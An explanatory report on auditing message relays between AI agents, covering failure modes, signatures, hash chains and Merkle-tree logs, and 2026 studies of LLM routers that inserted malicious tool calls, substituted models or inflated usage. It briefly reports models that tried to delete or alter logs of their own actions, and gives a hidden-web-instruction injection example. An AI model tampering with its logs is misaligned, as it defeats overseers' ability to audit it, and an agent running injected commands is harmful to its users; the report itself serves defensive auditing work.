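# Auditing whether relays record and forward AI agents' messages without alteration

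## What would it mean for a relay to record and forward messages faithfully?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a search, placing an order or writing to another agent, and uses the results to choose the next ones. When agents of different people or firms deal with each other, their messages often pass through a relay, which is any intermediary that passes messages between parties. Many relays also keep a log, and if a deal goes wrong, that log may be the only account of who told whom what. Auditing a relay means checking from the outside, without trusting it, that the messages it delivered and recorded both match what the sender sent.

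### Relays and the parties around them

Relays go by several names. A gateway is a shared point through which an organisation sends its traffic to outside services. A broker collects messages from many senders and delivers each to its receiver. An orchestrator splits a job among several agents and carries instructions and results between them. A tool proxy passes calls between an agent and the tools it may use, such as a calendar or a payment system. A model API router passes an agent's requests to one of several companies that run language models. The names overlap, and a single product may do more than one of these jobs.

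*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes PayPal's gateway, which by September 2026 served more than 12,000 developers and handled roughly 200 billion tokens (word fragments) a day. The gateway has to read each request, because the body contains the name of the requested model, and it often has to translate the request into another provider's format. For some uses it also blocks messages that contain personal or payment data, or removes the data. A relay that alters a model's reply can change what an agent does as well as what it reads, because the reply may contain a shell command that a coding agent then runs on the developer's machine, as Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*.

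An audit involves five roles. The sender writes the message, the relay carries it, and the receiver gets it. The log operator stores the record, and may be the relay itself or a separate company. The auditor checks the records without trusting the relay or the log operator. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) asks anyone making a claim about an agent to name the writer of each record that supports it, since a record's worth depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it.

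### One order and five failures

Suppose that agent A, acting for a buyer, sends a message through relay R to agent B, acting for a seller: "400 units at $12.50, delivery by Friday if payment clears". R forwards the message and also writes it to a log that R operates. An auditor would like to compare the text A sent, the text B received and the text in the log. If R has recorded and forwarded the message faithfully, all three are the same.

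R may change the price in transit from $12.50 to $13.50. B agrees to $13.50 and bills the buyer $5,400. If R logs $12.50, comparing the log with B's copy exposes the change. If R logs $13.50, the log matches B's copy, and only A's copy can show that both are wrong. Operators of model gateways have much the same power. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) describes how an operator could substitute a cheaper model, alter a response or fabricate a usage record while returning a normal-looking reply.

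R may also deliver the order intact but log it incorrectly. Suppose the log entry ends at "delivery by Friday" and omits the condition that lets B hold the goods back if payment is late. If the payment is late and B holds the goods back, B will appear from the log to have missed an unconditional deadline.

R could also drop the order. It may even log the message correctly but never forward it, leaving A waiting for goods when B never received the order. A relay can also drop only part of what it receives. According to *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026), when a conversation exceeds a gateway's own length limit, the gateway may silently discard part of the history or cut the model's response short.

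In the fourth case, B receives the order and ships the goods, but R never logs the message. This can happen without bad intent. PayPal's gateway originally sent its usage records (who called which model, and at what cost) through an in-memory queue. Sasidharan and colleagues report that the queue silently lost data when it was full, when retries ran out, when a server shut down and when a client disconnected early. They moved the record into the proxy's own access log, which also covers interrupted requests, though a hard crash can still lose a few seconds of entries. The lost data were usage records, not message text, but a message log that relied on such a queue would lose entries in the same ways.

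Finally, R may deliver and log the order correctly, but a month later someone with access to the log may change $12.50 to $13.50 to match an inflated invoice. An ordinary database may not keep a trace of the edit. *Auditable Agents* (2026) surveyed existing approaches to recording what agents do and found only two with any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. The next section covers how often relays alter or lose messages.

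### When a change counts as an alteration

Requiring the three texts to be identical byte for byte is too strict. HTTP, which carries most web traffic, allows intermediaries to reorder header fields, merge fields that share a name and convert messages between protocol versions. Backman, Richer and Sporny (2024) conclude in the internet standard *HTTP Message Signatures* that the receiver's bytes may differ from the sender's without any change of meaning. They consider it impractical to define strictly which changes are safe, and leave each application to choose which parts of a message matter.

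For the order, those parts would be the text, the names of A and B, a sequence number and the time of sending. The parties then need a canonical form, one agreed way to write these parts byte for byte. Otherwise "$12.5" and "$12.50" would count as different prices.

Some relays change content on purpose and with permission. PayPal's gateway can replace a customer's details with realistic stand-ins before a request goes to an outside model provider, then restore the originals in the reply. An auditor can accept such a change only if a written rule already allowed it. Zhao sets similar conditions for claims about agents in general, and "Our gateway forwards everything faithfully" meets none of them. Before anyone reads the evidence, a claim must specify the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

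### Six properties

"Faithful" therefore covers several requirements, and a relay can meet some and fail others. The table states each requirement as it applies to the order and gives a case where a relay fails only that one.

| Property | What it requires | How it can fail alone |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A really sent the message that bears A's name | R invents a second order, delivers it to B and logs exactly what it delivered |
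| Integrity of the delivered message | B received what A sent | R delivers $13.50 and logs $12.50, or logs the order and drops it |
| Integrity of the log | The entry matches what A sent, and still does at the time of the audit | B receives the right price, but the log entry is wrong from the start or someone edits it later |
| Order and time | The log shows when A's messages went out, and in what sequence | A orders and then cancels; R delivers both in turn but logs the cancellation first |
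| Completeness | Every message that should be in the log is there | R delivers the order intact and logs nothing |
| Same log for everyone | A, B and the auditor see the same entries | R shows A and the auditor the true log, and shows B another with a different price |

Each of these properties can hold without the others, so each needs its own evidence. Alshammari and Bahsi (2026), in *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging*, set out what each item of evidence supports. A sender's signature is evidence of who wrote the message, but not that anyone logged or received it. Proof that a message is in the log does not show that it reached the receiver. A receipt signed by the receiver supports the claim that the message arrived, but does not show that the receiver then acted on it. Their checking program therefore does not infer receipt from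 a success code or a log entry. The distinction matters in the example of the dropped order, where R's log is accurate in every word, but a reader who took it as proof of delivery would blame B.

Financial auditors distinguish completeness, which means that every event that happened was recorded, from occurrence, which means that the recorded events happened. Zhao applies this distinction to agents and notes that no field in a log reveals an event that nobody recorded. Even a log that nobody can edit unnoticed can omit half the traffic. *Notarized Agents* (2026) gives the extreme case of an empty log, from which an agent's owner cannot tell whether the agent did nothing or acted where no one was recording.

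In *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, an internet standard for logs of signed statements, Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues warn readers not to assume that entries appear in the order their authors issued them, unless the log's policy promises it. The time in a signed record is also only the signer's claim. A log may also give different parties conflicting proofs about what is at the same position, which the standard calls equivocation, and each party may find nothing wrong when it looks at its own copy.

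### Why an encrypted connection is not enough

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind "https" addresses, detects tampering only within a single connection. A message that goes through R usually travels over two, one from A to R and another from R to B. On each connection, TLS stops outsiders from reading the order or changing it unnoticed. But R is an endpoint of both, so it decrypts the order from A and then encrypts whatever it sends to B. If R changes the price in between, both connections still work normally and neither A nor B sees a warning.

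Xie and colleagues describe this arrangement in model API routers, where every prompt, reply and tool call is readable inside the router for the duration of the request. The agent cannot tell whether the reply is the provider's own or a substitute. A relay that has to read a request to route it, translate it or remove personal data must be able to decrypt it, so this is not a misuse of TLS. Backman and colleagues conclude more generally that TLS cannot guarantee end-to-end integrity when such a gateway is in the path. The integrity protection therefore has to be attached to the message itself.

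### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a message of any length into a 32-byte hash. NIST, the US standards institute, calls such a method secure when it is computationally infeasible to find a message that matches a given hash, or two different messages with the same hash. Changing one digit of the price will almost certainly change the hash, so A and B can check that they hold the same order by comparing their hashes, provided they wrote the order in the same canonical form.

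A and B must compare those bytes over a path that R does not control. If A sends the order and its hash together through R, then R can change the price, compute the hash of the new text and forward both, and B's check will still succeed. *MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026) states that a hash without a secret authenticates nothing by itself, because anyone who can alter the message can also recompute the hash.

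A digital signature supplies the secret, a private key that A keeps to itself. The private key is a number matched to another number, the public key, which anyone may know. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) specifies how the pair works. A computes H(m), the hash of the order m in canonical form, combines it with the private key to produce a signature s, and sends m and s together. B hashes the text it receives and uses A's public key to test whether s fits that hash. If R has changed the price, the test fails, and R cannot make a new signature that fits because it lacks the private key. B can also give m and s to an auditor, who can repeat the test without having to trust B.

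Signatures can expose three of the five failures. B detects the changed price at once, as long as B refuses unsigned messages. If the log stores A's signature beside the text, the auditor can detect the missing payment condition and the edit made a month later, since neither text fits the signature. Signatures do not reveal the dropped order or the unlogged order, because the signature disappears along with the message and what remains verifies correctly. Removing a whole entry from the log also breaks no signature, which is one reason log operators link entries into hash chains, the subject of a later section. A signature does not prevent replay either. R could deliver Monday's order again on Thursday, and the copy would still verify. The canonical form should therefore contain a sequence number and a time, which B can check against earlier messages.

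A's signature protects only the parts of the message it covers. The standard for signing HTTP messages lets the signer choose those parts but does not cover the body directly, so the signer has to include a hash of the body to protect it. If an application signed only the address and the date, a relay could change the price and the signature would still be valid.

The main objection to signatures is the practical burden of creating, storing and replacing a private key for every agent. Lun and colleagues also consider agent software a poor place to keep keys because it tends to leak what it holds. They propose sending each message over several routes and accepting the version that a strict majority of the routes report. This avoids keys, but it depends on most routes being honest and gives no protection when everything goes through R, as in the example. Their concern about keys is still fair.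 According to NIST, the security of the whole method depends on keeping the private key secret. A thief who has A's key can place orders that verify as A's. An auditor working a year later also needs a reliable record of which key belonged to A at the time, and of any date on which A reported it stolen.

### A faithful record of a false message

Even if all six properties hold, the record shows only what the agents said. A's order mentions a payment, but no log of messages can show that the buyer has the money. If B replies "shipped on Thursday", a signed and correctly logged copy proves that the reply came from the holder of B's key, but not that the goods have left the warehouse. Birkholz and colleagues note that registering a statement in their logs proves only that its issuer produced it, and that issuers can make false statements by mistake or on purpose.

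The same applies when someone manipulates the sender. If someone uses a hidden instruction on a web page to trick A into ordering 4,000 units instead of 400, A signs the larger order, R forwards it unchanged, and the log records it accurately. The relay's auditor has no fault to report, even though the order is not what the buyer wanted.

Agents can narrow the gap somewhat by attaching evidence to their messages. *PCM* (2026) proposes messages that carry proof of the events they report, so that a receiver can check that a certain tool call took place. The paper states that the proof cannot show that the result still stands, since a later event may have undone it, or that something did not happen, because the sender chooses which records to disclose. It also states that the proof depends on a trusted signer to write the underlying records honestly, so an auditor must find out who runs that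 signer before relying on the proof.

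## How often do relays or agents alter what they carry or record?

In 2026 four research groups published tests of commercial relays that sell access to language models. Outright sabotage was rare. In the largest test, 9 of 428 routers inserted malicious code into replies. More often, a relay returned answers that differed from the official service's or reported more usage than the request could explain, and the researchers usually could not tell why. As customers, all four groups could compare replies with the official service's, and two also checked usage and charges, but none could inspect a relay's stored log of messages.

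### Routers that inserted malicious code

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid routers from online shops and 400 free ones from public communities. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code, about 2% of the total. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a detailed account of the study, the researchers sent a coding agent's requests through each router and ran every returned tool call in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, watching for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. They counted a router only if it had rewritten a tool call into a command or software package under an attacker's control. The 2% figure therefore excludes any router that only reworded a reply or cut part of it.

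The count may also be low because two of the nine routers hid what they did. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other misbehaved only when the agent was running commands without asking its user on certain kinds of software project. A short trial could have missed both. The later section on sampling covers this problem with test messages.

The figures do not show whether paid routers are safer. One in 28 is 3.6%, but even with a random sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.1% and 18%, and this sample was not random.

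Some routers misused what they carried without necessarily changing it. Liu and colleagues planted decoy credentials in the traffic, and someone later used Amazon Web Services credentials that had passed through 17 of the free routers. Someone also emptied a decoy cryptocurrency wallet whose key had passed through one of them. Comparing the sent and delivered messages would not reveal this theft, because a router can copy a credential and still deliver the message intact.

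An honest router can also pass on a message that another router has altered. Requests often go through several routers in a row, and the customer typically configures only the first, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*. When Liu and colleagues set up weakly protected relays as decoys, strangers built them into working routes, and 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, passed through them. In 401 of those sessions the agent ran commands without asking for approval, so an altered command could have run at once.

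### What an altered reply does to a coding agent

Liu and colleagues counted malicious routers but did not follow the consequences for real users. In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the consequences in a laboratory. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls by hand, some to steal private data or run hostile programs and others to add faulty code or unsafe software packages. A router they controlled then inserted one call into each run of a coding agent working on a real bug-fixing task. Testing all 400 calls on three tasks took 1,200 runs per configuration.

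None of the four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) blocked any malicious calls under any permission setting in the study, including settings with automatic review. The review requests went through the same router, so the router could tamper with the review as well.

The agents still did most of their ordinary work. In tests of Claude Code with four language models, Fu and colleagues found that the share of tasks completed fell by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points. A developer who checked only whether the bug was fixed would probably not notice the attack. In one run, the agent was fixing a bug in a code-checking tool when the router inserted an unrelated command, which ran without review and downloaded and ran an outside program.

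Separate checks stopped too few of the malicious calls. A list of approved web domains and software packages stopped 31% to 44%. Language models acting as reviewers, which the researchers contacted directly rather than through the router, stopped 39% to 64%. Both methods also blocked harmless calls, which made up 30% to 44% of the calls the approved list blocked.

Every run contained an attack, so these percentages show what happens once a router attacks, not how often routers attack. The 2% figure from the field doesn't give the share of messages that routers alter either, since a malicious router may carry little traffic or change few of its replies. The laboratory result comes from three tasks, with one run for each pairing of task and malicious call. It is good evidence that these agents had no way to recognise an altered reply, but the exact rates could differ with other tasks or stricter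 controls.

### Answers from the wrong model

A relay can also send a request to a model other than the one the customer chose. In the earlier example, this would be like R taking A's order to another seller and presenting the reply as B's.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked for such substitutions in eight models at each of three popular resellers. They used fingerprinting, which compares a service's replies to set questions with the replies of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases (46%), the replies best matched a model other than the advertised one. Three more matched the right model only loosely. When the researchers tried the method on services whose models they knew, it wrongly flagged 3% of tests on honest services and missed 5% of substitutions. At that rate, 24 tests on honest services would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so error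 alone is unlikely to explain 11 mismatches. However, the three resellers were not a random sample, so the result is weak evidence about the other 14 resellers the researchers identified.

*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* reports a similar test of ten gateways, which found wide differences between them. At one gateway, 13% of the replies sold as GPT-5 resembled GPT-5's. At another, 97% did, the same share as for replies straight from OpenAI. The researchers also held 25-turn conversations and checked whether the model remembered facts from earlier turns. Near the end, OpenAI's own GPT-4o service passed the check in all five conversations, but one gateway passed in one of five. Either a weaker model or missing conversation history could explain the failures.

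Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested more recent models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, at 20 relays in October 2026. For each model they chose 25 questions that the official service answered well and cheaper models often missed. They asked each question five times and flagged relays whose accuracy differed from the official service's by more than chance would readily explain. They flagged seven of the ten low-price relays and two of the ten that charged the official price or more. A gap at least this wide would arise about 7% of the time if price made no difference, so the study does not establish that cheap relays are worse.

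A relay that a test doesn't flag may still be substituting models. Wu and colleagues mixed official answers with answers from cheaper models to see how much substitution their test would detect. When a quarter of the answers came from Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of GPT-6 Astra, the test detected the substitution every time, but it did so only 4% of the time when they came from GPT-6 Luna.

Some results also changed when Wu and colleagues repeated the test at 19 of the relays 11 to 18 days later. The test flagged six relays in both rounds, three only in the first and two only in the second. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because several of the accuracy gaps were small. But one relay that had matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy in the first round fell 25 percentage points behind in the second. It sometimes replied that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, and sometimes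 answered the same question correctly. The relay may have been sending part of its traffic to an older model.

The same study found no malicious code in 3,332 replies to programming and setup requests. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' findings, because if 2% of relays insert malicious code, a sample of 20 relays will probably contain none. The requests were also isolated questions with no credentials or running tools, so they might not have triggered a relay that inserts code only in longer or less supervised sessions.

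### Tool permissions and usage records

Wu and colleagues also checked whether relays followed an instruction not to call any tools. In the first round, four relays returned a total of 30 tool calls anyway, 24 of them from one relay. The official services returned none, and neither did any relay in the second round. The researchers did not run the calls, but an agent that trusted the relay might have run them.

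The usage count is one of the few relay records that a customer can compare with an outside reference. For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service. In one case, two relays reported 4,416 tokens when the official count was 36. Customers pay by the token, so the difference can affect the bill.

At six relays, Wu and colleagues could also see the account balance, and every charge matched the reported usage and listed prices to the cent. But one of those six was also among the five with inflated counts, and it charged for the extra tokens. Because its bill matched its own record, finding the error required comparing that record with the official count for the same request, much as A's copy of the order would reveal the error if R had logged the wrong price.

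In the test of ten gateways, two charged more for GPT-4o than their own prices and reported usage implied, one by 7.6% and the other by 62.8%. The other eight charged the implied amount.

### Malice, cost-cutting, faults and permitted changes

The inserted malicious code is the clearest evidence of malice, but the relay's operator may not be responsible for it. Help Net Security reports that in March 2026 attackers inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, a widely used open-source router, and gained access to the requests and replies that affected systems handled. An operator running the compromised software could have altered messages without knowing it.

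Zhang and colleagues do not claim to know the operators' intentions, but many of the substitutions were plausibly made to cut costs. Two resellers' replies under the name GPT-5 most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Two other mismatches pointed to larger relatives of the advertised models, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. Such a swap would not normally save money, so a routing error or a fingerprinting mistake seems more likely. Substitution also does not explain every poor result. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the correct fingerprint, yet their accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, against 84% for Google's own service.

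Most of what Wu and colleagues saw also has more than one explanation:

| Observation | Explanation that suggests misconduct | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate answers | An undisclosed cheaper model | Added instructions, different settings or stored answers |
| Tool calls despite a ban | The relay inserted them | The model ignored the ban, or a fault arose in translating the reply |
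| Thousands of extra input tokens | The relay inflated the count | The relay added real instructions to each request |

One relay reported about 59,500 extra tokens per request for Claude Opus 5 and gave less accurate answers than the official service. It appeared to wrap each request in instructions for a coding program, which could account for both the extra tokens and the lower accuracy. The wrapper was part of the service if the seller disclosed it and the customer accepted it; otherwise, the customer paid for text nobody had asked for. An auditor could not tell which happened from the replies alone, and would need the seller's written terms and a record of what the relay sent onward.

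### Message logs and relays between companies

These studies don't report how often entries in message logs are missing, incorrect or edited. Agents may also try to change records. In August 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that in internal tests its models had sometimes tried and failed to delete or change logs of their actions, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says*.

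The findings are also a poor guide to relays between companies' own agents. Liu and colleagues left out enterprise and invitation-only services, and most of their routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities. Wu and colleagues excluded relays that require a company registration. Fu and colleagues tested coding agents in a laboratory, not agents negotiating or placing orders for different firms.

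Alteration could be rarer when relays carry messages between companies. Individuals without transparent identities ran 15 of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified. A company's relay supplier is more likely to have a known name and a contract it could lose, but it may have other reasons to interfere. For example, a marketplace that runs the relay and earns a commission on each sale would gain from raising the price in A's order.

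## How do hash chains and Merkle trees expose a changed log?

Hash chains and Merkle trees link a log's records with hashes, so a later edit or deletion can be detected if someone other than the log operator holds an earlier hash of the log. Neither can show whether a record was correct when the operator wrote it.

### Building a hash chain

Suppose R's log holds eight messages between A and B, and the order for 400 units at $12.50 is the fifth. For each record, R computes a hash over the record together with the previous hash:

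h_i = H(record_i, h_(i-1))

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, record_i is the i-th message in canonical form, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. Each hash depends on all the records up to that point and on their order, so the last hash, h_8, is a fingerprint of the whole log.

If someone changes the price in record 5 to $13.50, an auditor who recomputes H(record_5, h_4) gets a value that differs from the stored h_5. Replacing the stored h_5 only moves the mismatch to h_6, because R computed h_6 from the old h_5. Deleting record 5 is also detectable, because record 6 would then follow record 4, and H(record_6, h_4) does not equal the stored h_6. Swapping two records also causes a mismatch.

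### Rewriting the chain or cutting off its end

Computing the chain requires no secret, so after changing the price, R can recompute h_5 to h_8, store the new values, and pass every check again. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed log format for AI agents, gives a time of about 0.11 milliseconds per record. At that rate, one computer could rebuild a chain of a million records in about two minutes. R can also delete records 7 and 8 and present the remaining six, which form a valid chain because nothing in record 6 shows that more messages followed.

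The remedy is a checkpoint, a signed statement of the log's length and latest hash at one moment, which R gives to someone outside its control. If the auditor holds a checkpoint with length 8 and the original h_8, a rebuilt chain will end in a different hash and a shortened chain will have too few records. R's signature stops R from claiming that the auditor invented the checkpoint. Signing achieves little if R keeps the only copy, because R could sign the rebuilt version as well. R can still rewrite any records it logged after the checkpoint.

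*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes a service that certifies when it received a document, without requiring its clients to trust it. Each certificate contains the document's hash, a sequence number, the time, and data from the previous certificate, including a hash of that certificate's own links. To back-date a document, the service would have to insert it among certificates that other clients already hold, which would require finding two inputs with the same hash. Anyone who doubts a certificate can ask one client after another for their certificates, so the only remaining attack is to fabricate a chain longer than the most suspicious challenger would check.

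A widely distributed checkpoint makes that attack much harder. Surety, which has used the scheme since 1995, has printed its current hash in the New York Times, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020). Surety could not alter every printed copy afterwards.

Haber and Stornetta also considered a telephone switch that would require linking information from the previous call before processing the next. A message relay could similarly sign its latest chain hash and attach it to every message it delivers. The recipient of message 6 would then hold h_5, and R could not change the order without contradicting its own signature. This would spread checkpoints among the agents with little overhead, but only if the agents keep them.

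### Keys that change after every entry

Some machines rarely contact anyone who could hold a checkpoint. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to protect the entries that such a machine wrote before an attacker broke in. This approach is called forward-secure logging, and the earlier *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) sets out the steps.

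The machine and a trusted server start with the same secret key, k_0. For each entry, the machine extends a hash chain and then uses the current key, k_j, to compute a tag over the newest chain value. Only someone with that key can produce a valid tag. The machine then computes the next key, k_(j+1) = H(k_j), and erases k_j.

An attacker who breaks in after entry 100 finds k_101. Computing k_100 from k_101 would require reversing the hash, which is infeasible, so the attacker cannot produce a valid tag for a changed version of entry 100 or any earlier entry. The server can compute every key from k_0 and check all the tags. If the attacker deletes old entries, the server will discover the gap when the machine next reports. However, the attacker controls everything the machine writes after the break-in, and can also alter the newest entry if the break-in comes before the machine has replaced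 its key.

The method works when someone gets into R's log a month later and edits the price. It does not help if R is dishonest from the start, because R can keep k_0 instead of erasing it and recompute every tag. The server could also forge tags, so an auditor has to trust whoever runs it.

*PALA-1* (Sparysh and Verteletskyi, 2026) proposes a compact record format for AI systems and robots that cannot reach an outside witness, an independent party that signs checkpoints. A relay between two companies is online by definition, so its operator has less excuse for not sharing its checkpoints.

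### Finding one message with a Merkle tree

A hash chain is slow to check. To test the order against h_8, the auditor also needs records 6, 7 and 8. In a log of a million messages, the auditor might need hundreds of thousands of other people's records. With a Merkle tree, the auditor needs only a few hashes instead of those records.

R first hashes each record separately, giving t1 to t8. It then hashes these in pairs, so that t56 = H(t5, t6), and continues pairing until one hash, the root, remains:

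```
                     root
               /              \
          t1234                t5678
         /     \              /     \
      t12       t34        t56       t78
      / \       / \        / \       / \
    t1   t2   t3   t4    t5   t6   t7   t8
                         |
                     the order
```

The root replaces h_8 in the checkpoint. Changing any record changes its hash and every hash above it, up to the root.

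Suppose the auditor has the text of the order from A and a checkpoint with eight entries and this root. To show that the order is in the log, R supplies an inclusion proof of three hashes: t6, t78 and t1234. The auditor then takes four steps:

1. Hash A's text of the order to get t5.
2. Compute t56 = H(t5, t6).
3. Compute t5678 = H(t56, t78).
4. Compute H(t1234, t5678) and compare the result with the root in the checkpoint.

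If the log contains $13.50, the auditor's t5 differs from R's and the last step fails. R cannot fix this by changing the three hashes, because that would again require two different inputs with the same hash. The left and right positions in each step also establish that the order is the fifth entry.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 entries (2 to the power of 20) needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) reports that a test system could use 3 kilobytes of data to prove that a randomly chosen event was in a log of 80 million events. The paper estimates that a hash chain might need 800 megabytes for the same proof.

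### Showing that a newer log extends an older one

An inclusion proof ties a message to only one checkpoint. R could build a second log with the price at $13.50, sign its root and supply a valid inclusion proof for the altered order, so the auditor also needs to know that each new checkpoint keeps everything the older ones covered.

Suppose the auditor took a checkpoint just after R logged the order, when the log had five entries. That tree had t1234 on the left and t5 alone on the right, so its root was H(t1234, t5). The log now has eight entries and a new root. R supplies a consistency proof of four hashes, t5, t6, t78 and t1234, and the auditor makes two comparisons:

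- H(t1234, t5) must equal the old root.
- H(t1234, H(H(t5, t6), t78)) must equal the new root.

The same t1234 and t5 go into both calculations, so if the results match the old and new roots, the first five entries have not changed. If R altered the price between the two checkpoints, the old root requires the old t5 and the new root a different one, so no single t5 can produce both. R cannot hide a shortened log either, because a later checkpoint with fewer entries is evidence of a deletion.

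Crosby and Wallach introduced this kind of comparison for logs whose operator is untrustworthy from the start, whereas Schneier and Kelsey had dealt with a machine that is honest until an attacker takes it over. Guarding against an untrustworthy operator takes more work from everyone else, because senders must pass each new checkpoint to auditors immediately, at least one auditor must be honest, and some auditor must check every checkpoint. If the operator knows that nobody will check an entry, it can change that entry without being caught, even if the cryptography is sound.

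The computation required is modest. On one processor core, Crosby and Wallach's system logged 1,750 events a second, and 10,500 when other hardware computed the signatures.

### Certificate Transparency

Merkle-tree logs came into wide use through web security. A browser relies on a certificate, which is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a certain website. A wrongly issued certificate can let an impostor pose as the site. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie et al., 2013) specifies public logs of these certificates. Anyone can request a log's latest checkpoint, a consistency proof between two checkpoints, an inclusion proof for a given certificate, or the entries themselves.

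In 2021 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, replaced this specification with *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*. The new version lets a client fetch an inclusion proof, a checkpoint and a consistency proof in one request. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) proposes building the public logging into the certificate itself, partly because signatures that resist quantum computers are large.

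The same proofs work for agents' messages, but fewer parties check a message log. Website owners and browser makers have their own reasons to inspect a public log of certificates, while a log of private orders may have only A, B and one auditor to request proofs. If none of them requests any, R can rewrite the log without being caught.

### Logs designed for AI agents

In June 2026, Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the official documentation of eleven products that companies commonly use to trace their agents, and found none that made its stored traces tamper-evident (*NovaFabric*, 2026).

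Three designs from 2026 are meant to fill the gap. The August version of Sharif's Agent Audit Trail is a hash chain of records in a common data format. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) proposes a file that bundles a hash-chained log of one agent session with a signature, a public key and a program for checking them. Both are Internet-Drafts, which are proposals rather than adopted standards. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built and tested a system that combines a hash chain with Merkle trees.

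| Design | Who holds the signing key | Whether checkpoints leave the operator | Tamper tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit Trail | The agent, or a separate recorder such as a gateway; signatures are optional | Recommended but not required | None in the draft |
| AIVS | Whoever produces the bundle; signatures are optional | Only when that party hands over a bundle | None in the draft |
| Agent Flight Recorder | The operator | Yes, to a public blockchain, after every 100 records in the main tests | Edits, deletions, reordering and forks |

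An auditor should first check which parts of a record the hash covers. In AIVS, it covers seven fields: the row number, session, type of action, tool name, cost of the action, time and previous hash. It does not cover the action's inputs or outputs. If the order were in the inputs field, R could change $12.50 to $13.50, and every hash and the signature over them would still verify. The cost field would not expose the change, because it holds the cost of performing the action, not the price in the message.

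Stone left these fields out deliberately, so that an operator can shorten long outputs and remove passwords without breaking the chain. The operator could still do both if the chain included hashes of the inputs and full outputs, computed after the passwords were removed and before the outputs were shortened. As the draft stands, an intact AIVS chain is evidence of which actions took place and in what order, but not of what any message contained.

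Stone's checking program arrives inside the bundle, so a dishonest operator could supply one that approves anything. The draft directs companies that prohibit running bundled programs to a separately distributed version, but an auditor should always use that version.

The Agent Audit Trail hashes the complete previous record, so it does not have this gap. But Sharif forbids storing raw messages in the log, so operators store hashes instead. An auditor can confirm that A's copy of the order matches the logged hash, but cannot read the order from the log. If neither A nor B kept a copy, the auditor cannot settle a dispute about the price from the hash alone.

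Privacy law sometimes requires deleting a record, which is harder to handle in a chain. Sharif replaces the deleted record with a "tombstone" that keeps the original record's hash, so the next link can still be checked against it. But neither that link nor the original signature covers the tombstone's new text, including the stated reason for the deletion. R could therefore remove an awkward order and claim that the deletion was a privacy request. The tombstone still shows that a record existed, and an auditor can ask to see the request.

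A log can also lack its ending because the agent crashed. Sharif's draft recommends closing each session with a record that contains a hash over all the earlier links. If the agent crashes before writing that record, a monitoring system should add a substitute. Someone could therefore delete the last few messages and blame a crash, unless an outsider already held a checkpoint covering any of them. The draft recommends storing the closing hash in a separate system but doesn't require it.

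### Who holds the keys

Sharif prefers to have a gateway or other separate component write the records, arguing that it has no incentive to omit or alter them. This is reasonable when the concern is that an agent might hide its own actions, but it does not hold when the recorder is a relay with a stake in the deal, because the relay is then the party that needs auditing.

In AIVS, the public key comes in the same bundle as the log it is meant to authenticate. Someone who rewrites the log can sign it with a new key and enclose that key instead, so the auditor must get the right key from another source. Stone acknowledges this and notes that an agent that controls its own logging could invent a whole session with a valid chain.

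NovaFabric signs the record of each agent run, adds a trusted timestamp and enters it in a Merkle-tree log. Its checks rejected all three kinds of tampering that Seyedkazemi Ardebili tried. But whoever holds the signing key can still sign a false record, and no later check will detect it.

### What the tamper tests covered

Bindschaedler and colleagues attacked a log of 10,000 records at ten positions, including the last two. They changed a record, deleted one, reordered records, or created a fork, a second history that starts the same as the original and then diverges. They repeated the attacks as they added each layer of protection. The table shows the share of attacks that each version of the system detected.

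| Attack | Hash chain only | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and published roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering records | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Creating a fork | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed changes to one position in ten, the final record, because no later record contained its hash. Merkle trees detected changes there because the system had already stored a hash of the final record when it completed the last tree.

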